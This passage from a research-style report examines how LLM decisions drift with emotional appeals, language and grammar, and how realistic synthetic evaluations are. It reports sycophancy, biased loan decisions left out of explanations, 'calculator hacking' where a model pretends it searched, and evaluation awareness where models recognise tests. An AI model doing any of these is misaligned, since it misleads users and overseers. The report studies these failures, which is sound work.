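| English | 18% | 3% | 11% |
| Arabic | 45% | 21% | 36% |
| Chinese | 18% | 8% | 43% |
| French | 18% | 12% | 43% |
| Spanish | 25% | 4% | 35% |
| Portuguese | 10% | 6% | 2% |

All three models agreed with the opinions more often in Arabic than in English, but they were not necessarily more deferential in Arabic. The opinions have no correct answers, so a model might express different views in different languages. Testing each opinion together with its opposite would help distinguish the two explanations, because a model that agrees with both is agreeing regardless of content. Without that check, these results may be another example of different starting points.

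Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, used questions with correct answers. They asked GPT-5.4 mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B the same multiple-choice questions in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. Half were about common misconceptions and half about academic and professional subjects, with 100 of each per language. After the model answered, the user objected without suggesting another answer. There are four possible outcomes:

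| | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | Robust | True sycophancy |
| First answer wrong | Honest uncertainty | Uninformed deference |

Models did not always keep more of their correct answers in the languages where they were more accurate. On the misconception questions, Qwen was right 70% of the time in English and 60% in Japanese, but it abandoned 64% of its correct answers in English and only 10% in Japanese. An English test would have greatly overstated how easily users could sway it in Japanese. GPT-5.4 mini was more accurate and more consistent, and it abandoned between 14% and 30% of its correct answers across all the languages and both sets of questions.

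Llama more often changed an answer that was already wrong, which happened in about 42% of all its trials. Counting only changed answers would make this look like the same failure as Qwen's in English, although Llama mostly lacked the knowledge to begin with. Across the three models, 40% to 45% of changes to wrong answers led to the correct answer.

A single correct answer doesn't prove that a model knows something, however. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, its accuracy is

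*k* + (1 − *k*) / 4.

On the academic and professional questions, Llama scored 63% in English and 44% in Japanese. The formula implies that about 20% of its correct answers in English were lucky guesses, compared with 42% in Japanese. The set of questions counted as known is therefore less reliable in the model's weaker languages. Asking each question several times with the options reordered would identify many of the guesses.

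Pokharel and Agrawal also come close to testing emotional framing. One objection was "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Another expressed the same doubt and added "It means a lot to me that you reconsider." The table shows how often each one made a model abandon a correct answer, averaged over the six languages:

| Model and questions | Plain doubt | Emotional appeal | Difference (points) |
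|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, misconceptions | 39% | 60% | +21 |
| Llama, academic and professional | 50% | 76% | +26 |
| Qwen, misconceptions | 25% | 41% | +16 |
| Qwen, academic and professional | 39% | 51% | +12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, misconceptions | 13% | 16% | +3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, academic and professional | 14% | 18% | +4 |

The two small models gave way much more often to the emotional appeal than to the plain doubt, but some of the difference may arise because only the appeal asks the model to reconsider. GPT-5.4 mini responded far more to a blunt correction followed by "Please reconsider your answer", abandoning 39% to 48% of its correct answers. Chun and Elkins likewise found that models resisted stories much better than direct orders.

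These averages combine all six languages, so they cannot show whether the emotional appeal was more effective in Japanese than in English. Splitting the two columns by language would directly estimate the interaction between language and emotional appeal. That estimate would still only cover objections to an answer the model had already given, which may work differently from a story in the original application.

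When Pokharel and Agrawal told the models to translate the question into English, reason in English and reply in the original language, true sycophancy fell by 16 to 34 points. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered it by 13 to 33 points, so most of the benefit probably came from reasoning rather than English. Results from a model that answers directly in Spanish may not apply to one that works through English, so an organisation that uses the English step should test the complete system.

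### Errors in second-language English

*Biases in the Blind Spot* tested whether language models approve fewer loans when applications contain grammatical mistakes, as those from non-native English speakers might. A model wrote two versions of each invented application with the same financial details, one in flawless English and one with frequent grammatical mistakes. Flawless English raised the approval rate by 3.5 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B (95% interval 1.1 to 6.0), 4.8 points for Gemma 3 27B and 2.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

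The published results do not show that the other four models lack the effect, because their entries in the table could mean either that the effect was not significant or that the researchers did not test for it in that model.

In one pair, a dental hygienist with an income of $55,816 and a credit score of 584 asked for $3,064 to pay legal expenses. Gemma 3 12B rejected the version with errors, citing the low credit score, and approved the version without errors, citing the applicant's low debts and stable job. A single pair could differ by chance, but the 3.5-point effect comes from 2,191 pairs. The model's explanations mentioned the quality of the English in only 1% of the cases where the decision changed, so a bank that read them would almost never notice the problem.

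The researchers looked for influences that models leave out of their explanations, so their main results exclude some larger effects. In a hiring task, for instance, better English raised a model's acceptance rate by 21.5 points, but the model usually mentioned this in its explanation. Language skills may be relevant to a job, but they have much less to do with whether someone will repay a loan.

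Both Gemma estimates exceed the 3-point limit Chun and Elkins set for a negligible effect, although part of each interval falls below it. The comparison is rough because the loan decisions in *Biases in the Blind Spot* involved weighing several facts, while Chun and Elkins used fixed thresholds. Still, an applicant's grammar could matter more than their hardship story, and a test that varies only emotion would not detect the effect of grammar.

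Errors could also distort a test of emotion. The financial part of an application may contain little more than numbers, while a plea is several sentences in the applicant's own words, so adding one in second-language English adds mistakes as well as emotion. If the emotion raised approvals by 3 points and the extra mistakes lowered them by 3, the measured drift would be zero. To separate the two effects, researchers need a neutral passage and a plea, each in both fluent and error-filled English, with the same number of mistakes in the two error-filled versions.

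The kind of mistake may matter too. A Mandarin speaker writing in English might regularly leave out articles and verb endings, whereas mistakes added by a model could look more like carelessness. A loan officer might reasonably hold carelessness against an applicant. Testing models on text from real second-language writers would show whether the models penalise the errors those applicants make.

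## How is ecological validity measured?

When a model adds grammatical mistakes to an invented loan letter, someone still has to check whether real applicants make the same mistakes. Researchers have four main ways to check how realistic a test is. They can ask experts whether individual cases look real, compare a whole set of cases with a real set, repeat the test on natural material, or predict what a system will do in use and later count what it did. Each method gives better evidence about real use than the one before it, but also costs more. Chun and Elkins used none of these methods for their loan and triage cases.

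### Do the cases look real?

The easiest check is to show the cases to experts in the field. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* divides their judgment into content realism, whether real users would bring this situation to the system, and stylistic realism, whether they would describe it this way. A believable story about a lost job can still lack stylistic realism if no applicant would write such polished prose.

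The researchers tried this with social workers in US schools who use a chatbot to prepare for meetings with teachers. A model wrote one set of example prompts from a short description of the work and three samples, and a second set from the same material plus a detailed template that social workers had helped fill in. Six social workers read five prompts from each set. Five of the six preferred the set made with the template, but three of the six had helped refine that template. If all six had chosen at random, at least five would still have picked the same set about 22% of the time.

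The workers' comments are more useful than the vote. One worker had seen all the situations in a classroom that year, but others said they would not ask a chatbot about an isolated incident, such as a teacher not helping a child open a snack bag. That prompt was therefore unrealistic even though the event was realistic. A loan test could have the same problem if it used a hardship that many people suffer but few would mention to a bank.

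Automatic scores are a weak substitute for these judgments. The framework's style score measures how close the generated prompts are to the expert-written samples, and it did not reflect the workers' preference. The researchers suspect this is because several workers had polished the samples together, so the samples may not resemble what one person types on a busy day. The content score runs from 0, for text no closer to the samples than random numbers are, to 1, for text as close as the samples are to each other. Almost any fluent paragraph about a school would probably score above 0.

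*AvalancheBench* (Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests AI data analysts on invented company records, including customer reviews and support documents, and uses a more demanding procedure to check their realism. A domain expert sees a generated item and a human-written one in random order and tries to pick out the generated one. The researchers revise the generator until the expert does little better than guessing.

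The strength of this evidence depends on the number of pairs. An expert who picks correctly in 11 of 20 pairs has a hit rate of 55%, but the 95% interval runs from 34% to 74%. Stopping at the first good result makes the problem worse. An expert whose true hit rate is 65% will get 11 or fewer right out of 20 about a quarter of the time. Over three rounds, the chance of at least one such result is 56%, even if the generator never improves.

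A model can judge far more pairs than a person can. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used a model to check simulated coding sessions at OpenAI. The judge was given a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had little information, and in 49.5%, almost exactly chance, when the simulator could use the original session, the code and a database of past tool responses. However, GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, so it may have missed flaws that another model or a programmer would notice.

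The main weakness of judging cases one at a time is that the mix of cases can be unrealistic even if each one looks real. Kłeczek and colleagues don't ask their experts to check how often each kind of case occurs, because a good data analyst should find the answer whatever the mix. That is reasonable for their purpose, but in a loan test, all the desperate letters might come from applicants just below the credit threshold, and an expert judging each letter separately wouldn't notice.

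### Does the whole set resemble real use?

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compare sets of conversations instead of single ones. Their method, realsim, starts from about 1,000 real English conversations with chatbots on 16 subjects, including 61 on finance and 62 on mental health. They summarise what each user was trying to do, then have a model play a user with the same task. They compare the real and simulated users on eight dimensions: intent, feedback to the chatbot, emotion, personal details, knowledge, length, complexity of language, and errors.

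For emotion, a program labels each sentence as anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral. The distance between the two sets is

½ × the sum of |real share − simulated share| over the seven labels.

Suppose 90% of real sentences are neutral and 10% express fear, while 80% of simulated sentences are neutral, 10% express fear and 10% express joy. The distance is ½ × (10 + 0 + 10) = 10 percentage points. A distance of 0 means the shares are identical.

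These are the results for five of the seven simulators that Liu and colleagues tested:

| User | Emotion distance | Personal-details distance | Words per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | – | – | 150 |
| UserLM, trained on real users' messages | 3.0 | 22.7 | 90 |
| GPT-4o mini, told to act as a human user | 18.8 | 49.6 | 418 |
| Gemma 3, told to act as a human user | 11.9 | 57.9 | 309 |
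| GPT-5.2, told to act as a human user | 5.2 | 58.0 | 659 |
| GPT-5.2, given a character to suit the task | 2.1 | 91.5 | 2,102 |

The simulated users tended to express more emotion than real ones and to praise the chatbot more. Joy was especially common. GPT-4o mini's grammatical error rate was less than a third of the real users' rate. A test built on such users would contain too few of the curt, confusing or badly written messages that real people send.

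GPT-5.2 with a detailed character came closest to real users on emotion, but it wrote 14 times as many words as they did and differed from them the most on personal details. A researcher who checked only emotion would have chosen one of the least realistic simulators.

The emotion distance can also be small when the emotions don't match at all. If 97% of sentences in both sets are neutral, and the rest express fear in the real set and joy in the simulated one, the distance is only 3 points, the same as UserLM's. The labels also describe the text, not necessarily the writer's feelings. Liu and colleagues found more sadness when real users worked on songs and poems than when they looked for brand names, probably because many songs are sad. For a test of hardship letters, it would make more sense to compare only the sentences that express emotion and to have people label some of them.

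Which model writes the cases can affect how intense they are. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) compared cyberbullying conversations written by three models with conversations between teenagers. The models reproduced the overall structure, such as the bullies' power over the victim, but GPT-4o toned down the harmful content and Grok-2 exaggerated it. If the same happens with pleas for money, two research teams could give different models the same instructions and get stories of very different intensity. The teenagers were playing assigned roles, so the human conversations were also staged.

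The main weakness of comparing distributions is that it doesn't measure how a model responds. Invented and real letters could match on all eight dimensions and still produce different drift if the model reacts to something nobody measured. They could also differ in length or grammar and produce the same drift. Researchers have to run the test on real material to find out whether the drift is the same.

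### Do the results hold on natural material?

Iyer, Wang and Koyejo (2026), in *SCENEBench*, did this for models that listen to audio. Most of their test clips are synthetic. They laid environmental sounds over recorded speech, for instance, and made a sound louder or quieter to imitate something approaching or moving away. They then collected 20 natural recordings for each of three tasks and tested the same five models. (A fourth task, recognising sounds such as coughs and laughter, already used real recordings.)

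Iyer and colleagues conclude that the models' overall ranking was largely preserved. This is how often the models correctly described the direction of movement when asked about it:

| Model | Synthetic clips (6,000) | Natural clips (20) | 95% interval, natural clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 57.2% | 15% | 5% to 36% |
| GPT-4o | 49.0% | 20% | 8% to 42% |
| Gemini | 32.2% | 20% | 8% to 42% |
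| DeSTA2 | 22.4% | 15% | 5% to 36% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 20.2% | 5% | 1% to 24% |

Qwen2-Audio scored highest on synthetic clips but tied for third on natural ones. There were only 20 natural clips, and first and third place differed by one clip, so the natural results can neither confirm nor refute the synthetic ranking. The fall in average accuracy, from 36.2% on synthetic clips to 15.0% on natural ones, is much clearer.

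Tests with synthetic clips, however, underestimated how well the models notice background sounds. When asked to describe a clip, the models mentioned the background sound in 13.6% of synthetic clips and 45.0% of natural ones. Iyer and colleagues explain that in many natural recordings the sound does not overlap all of the speech, which makes it easier to notice. On the multiple-choice version, GPT-4o had the worst score with synthetic clips, at 8.0%, but scored 70% with natural ones. The synthetic clips made one task too easy and another too hard, so no single correction would fix both.

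Preserving a ranking is a much weaker result than preserving the size of an effect. A ranking stays the same under any change that keeps the models in order, however much it stretches the gaps between them. In this invented example, three models decide on loan applications:

| Model | Drift on invented letters (points) | Drift on real letters (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.2 | +2 |
| B | +0.5 | +5 |
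| C | +1.0 | +10 |

The order is the same in both columns, and the correlation is 1. A lender could rightly choose model A from the invented letters alone. But all three models are well inside Chun and Elkins's 3-point equivalence range on invented letters, and two are far outside it on real ones. A lender already using model C would wrongly conclude from the invented letters that emotional letters hardly affect its decisions.

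Rankings are even less useful when most models show no drift, as in Chun and Elkins's immigration cases. Ranking models by accuracy wouldn't help either, because a model can become less accurate without its drift changing.

The biggest weakness of this method in practice is that natural material is scarce, and researchers may have chosen the little they use because it suits the test.

### Does the test predict behaviour in use?

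The most direct evidence comes from predicting a system's behaviour before release and checking the prediction afterwards. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies showing each kind was the forecast. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model.

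When the rate of a category of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past, were right in 7 of the 13. Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because some problems are always far more common than others, so a forecast of no change would probably also correlate well. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with a forecast of no change. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. It did better in the categories where rates had really changed, and was more accurate for 8 of the 11 categories in that group.

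The categories closest to emotional distress were among the less successful. These are the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Category | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

In all three cases, the previous model's rate predicted the actual rate better than the forecast did. The actual rate for emotional reliance was three times the forecast. The largest error in the study was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2.

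Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. Changes in what users wrote mattered less. They estimate that without those differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Tests of a bank's model outside the bank's own system may have similar errors.

The timing also makes the study a slightly weaker forecast. Williams and colleagues registered predictions before GPT-5.4's release, but the predictions they analysed came from an improved method registered about six weeks later. They had not yet looked at the results, so they could not fit the predictions to them.

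The data cover only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. They exclude ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the programming tool Codex (except in the separate study of coding sessions), employees' conversations, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. A bank or hospital would normally use the API or an enterprise product, and many applications are submitted as attachments. The largest study of real use therefore leaves out nearly all institutional decision-making.

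Outside researchers can't see such data, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The public data still predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Another limit of the method for tests of emotion is that it predicts how often something happens, not what causes it. If a bank's model wrongly approves 2% of applications that contain a plea, the figure doesn't show how many of the same applications it would have approved without the plea.

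### What if the model recognises the test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was real or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how others would oversee or grade it.

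| Measure | Handcrafted tests | Real ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy labels the conversation a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Model says it is being tested (tests of deceptive or rule-breaking behaviour only) | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

The conversations that Williams and colleagues simulated from real ones were within a factor of 2.6 of real use on every measure. The handcrafted tests were easy to recognise mainly because of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

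Many emotional test cases have similar clues. Chun and Elkins's prompts have labelled fields, a short list of numbers and a story marked as inadmissible, and few real letters look like that. If a model detects the test and applies the rule more strictly, the measured drift will be too small. Suppose a story raises approvals by 5 points when the model treats the case as real and has no effect when the model treats it as a test. If the model treats 90% of invented cases and 5% of real ones as tests, the drift is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points in the test and 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 points in use. The test would make a serious effect at the bank look negligible.

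A model could also err in the other direction, by treating an unusually sad story as a test of empathy and responding more generously than it would to a real applicant. If only the emotional version looks artificial, comparing it with the neutral control will mix the effect of emotion with the effect of recognising a test.

Nobody seems to have tested this for emotional cases in institutional decisions. The handcrafted tests in Williams and colleagues' comparison covered deception, cheating on tasks, programming, mathematics and other question answering. High recognition rates don't prove that behaviour changes. When asked, the separate copy could recognise ordinary tests of ability almost perfectly, but the model's own output during those tests never mentioned being tested. A direct experiment would put the same plea and neutral passage into both an obviously artificial case and a realistic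 file, then compare the drift.

### What does EU law require?

Article 10(4) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to train, validate and test them on data that takes account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system will operate, as far as the system's purpose requires. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits, examining asylum claims and prioritising emergency patients, but not handling complaints for a private company.

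These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for most of the uses listed in the Act, including lending. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws.

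The article sets a goal but no method or pass mark, and it does not mention emotion. Still, a provider that tested a Spanish lending system only on invented English letters would struggle to argue that its data fitted the setting. The duty applies to whoever develops the system or markets it under their own name, so it does not apply to a bank that only buys one. It would not normally apply to an academic test of a system already in use either.

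### What would each method require for one loan test?

The invented applicant has a credit score of 638, a son in hospital and a failing car, and the lender requires a score of 650. The lender might want to know whether the results of a test built from such cases apply to its own system.

To judge realism, the bank's loan officers would compare invented letters with real ones that have had personal details removed. With 200 pairs, the margin of error on how often they correctly identify the real letter would be about ±7 percentage points. They should also rate separately whether an applicant would tell the bank this story and whether an applicant would write it this way. "I sleep in the car park most nights" might be realistic in style but not in content, if people who sleep in car parks rarely apply for car loans.

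To compare distributions, the lender would take a random sample of several hundred applications and record how many contain a plea, how long and how emotional the pleas are, how many mistakes they contain, and what credit scores the writers have. The lender could also use these figures to estimate how much any drift matters. If the drift is 3 percentage points but only 8% of applications contain a plea, emotional text changes the overall approval rate by 0.08 × 3 = 0.24 percentage points, or 240 approvals per 100,000 applications.

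To see whether the results hold for real letters, the lender would write a calm version of each one, have someone check that the facts are unchanged, and measure the drift on both real and invented letters. The two drifts should differ by less than the 3 points the lender considers acceptable. If decisions flip as rarely as in Chun and Elkins's main experiment and the true difference is zero, the lender would need about 700 pairs of each kind for an 80% chance of confirming that the difference is under 3 points. With 20 pairs of each, the number of natural clips SCENEBench had per task, the margin of error would be roughly ±11 points.

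Prediction would require access to the lender's complete system. Before switching to a new model, the lender would run recent applications through it and record a forecast of how often it will approve people with scores below 650, with and without a plea. After the switch, the lender would check how close the forecast was to the actual rate, and whether it was closer than the old model's rate. The explicit rule makes this easier than in OpenAI's study, because the lender can count wrong approvals without using another model to judge them. But wrong approvals may be rare. If the model wrongly approves 1 in 1,000 applicants below the threshold, 10,000 such applications would contain only about 10 errors, and a count of 10 is compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 18 per 10,000.

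The lender could measure drift in live use by randomly sampling incoming letters and having the system also decide on a calm version of each, without acting on the second decision. It would need to repeat this from time to time, because what applicants write can change.
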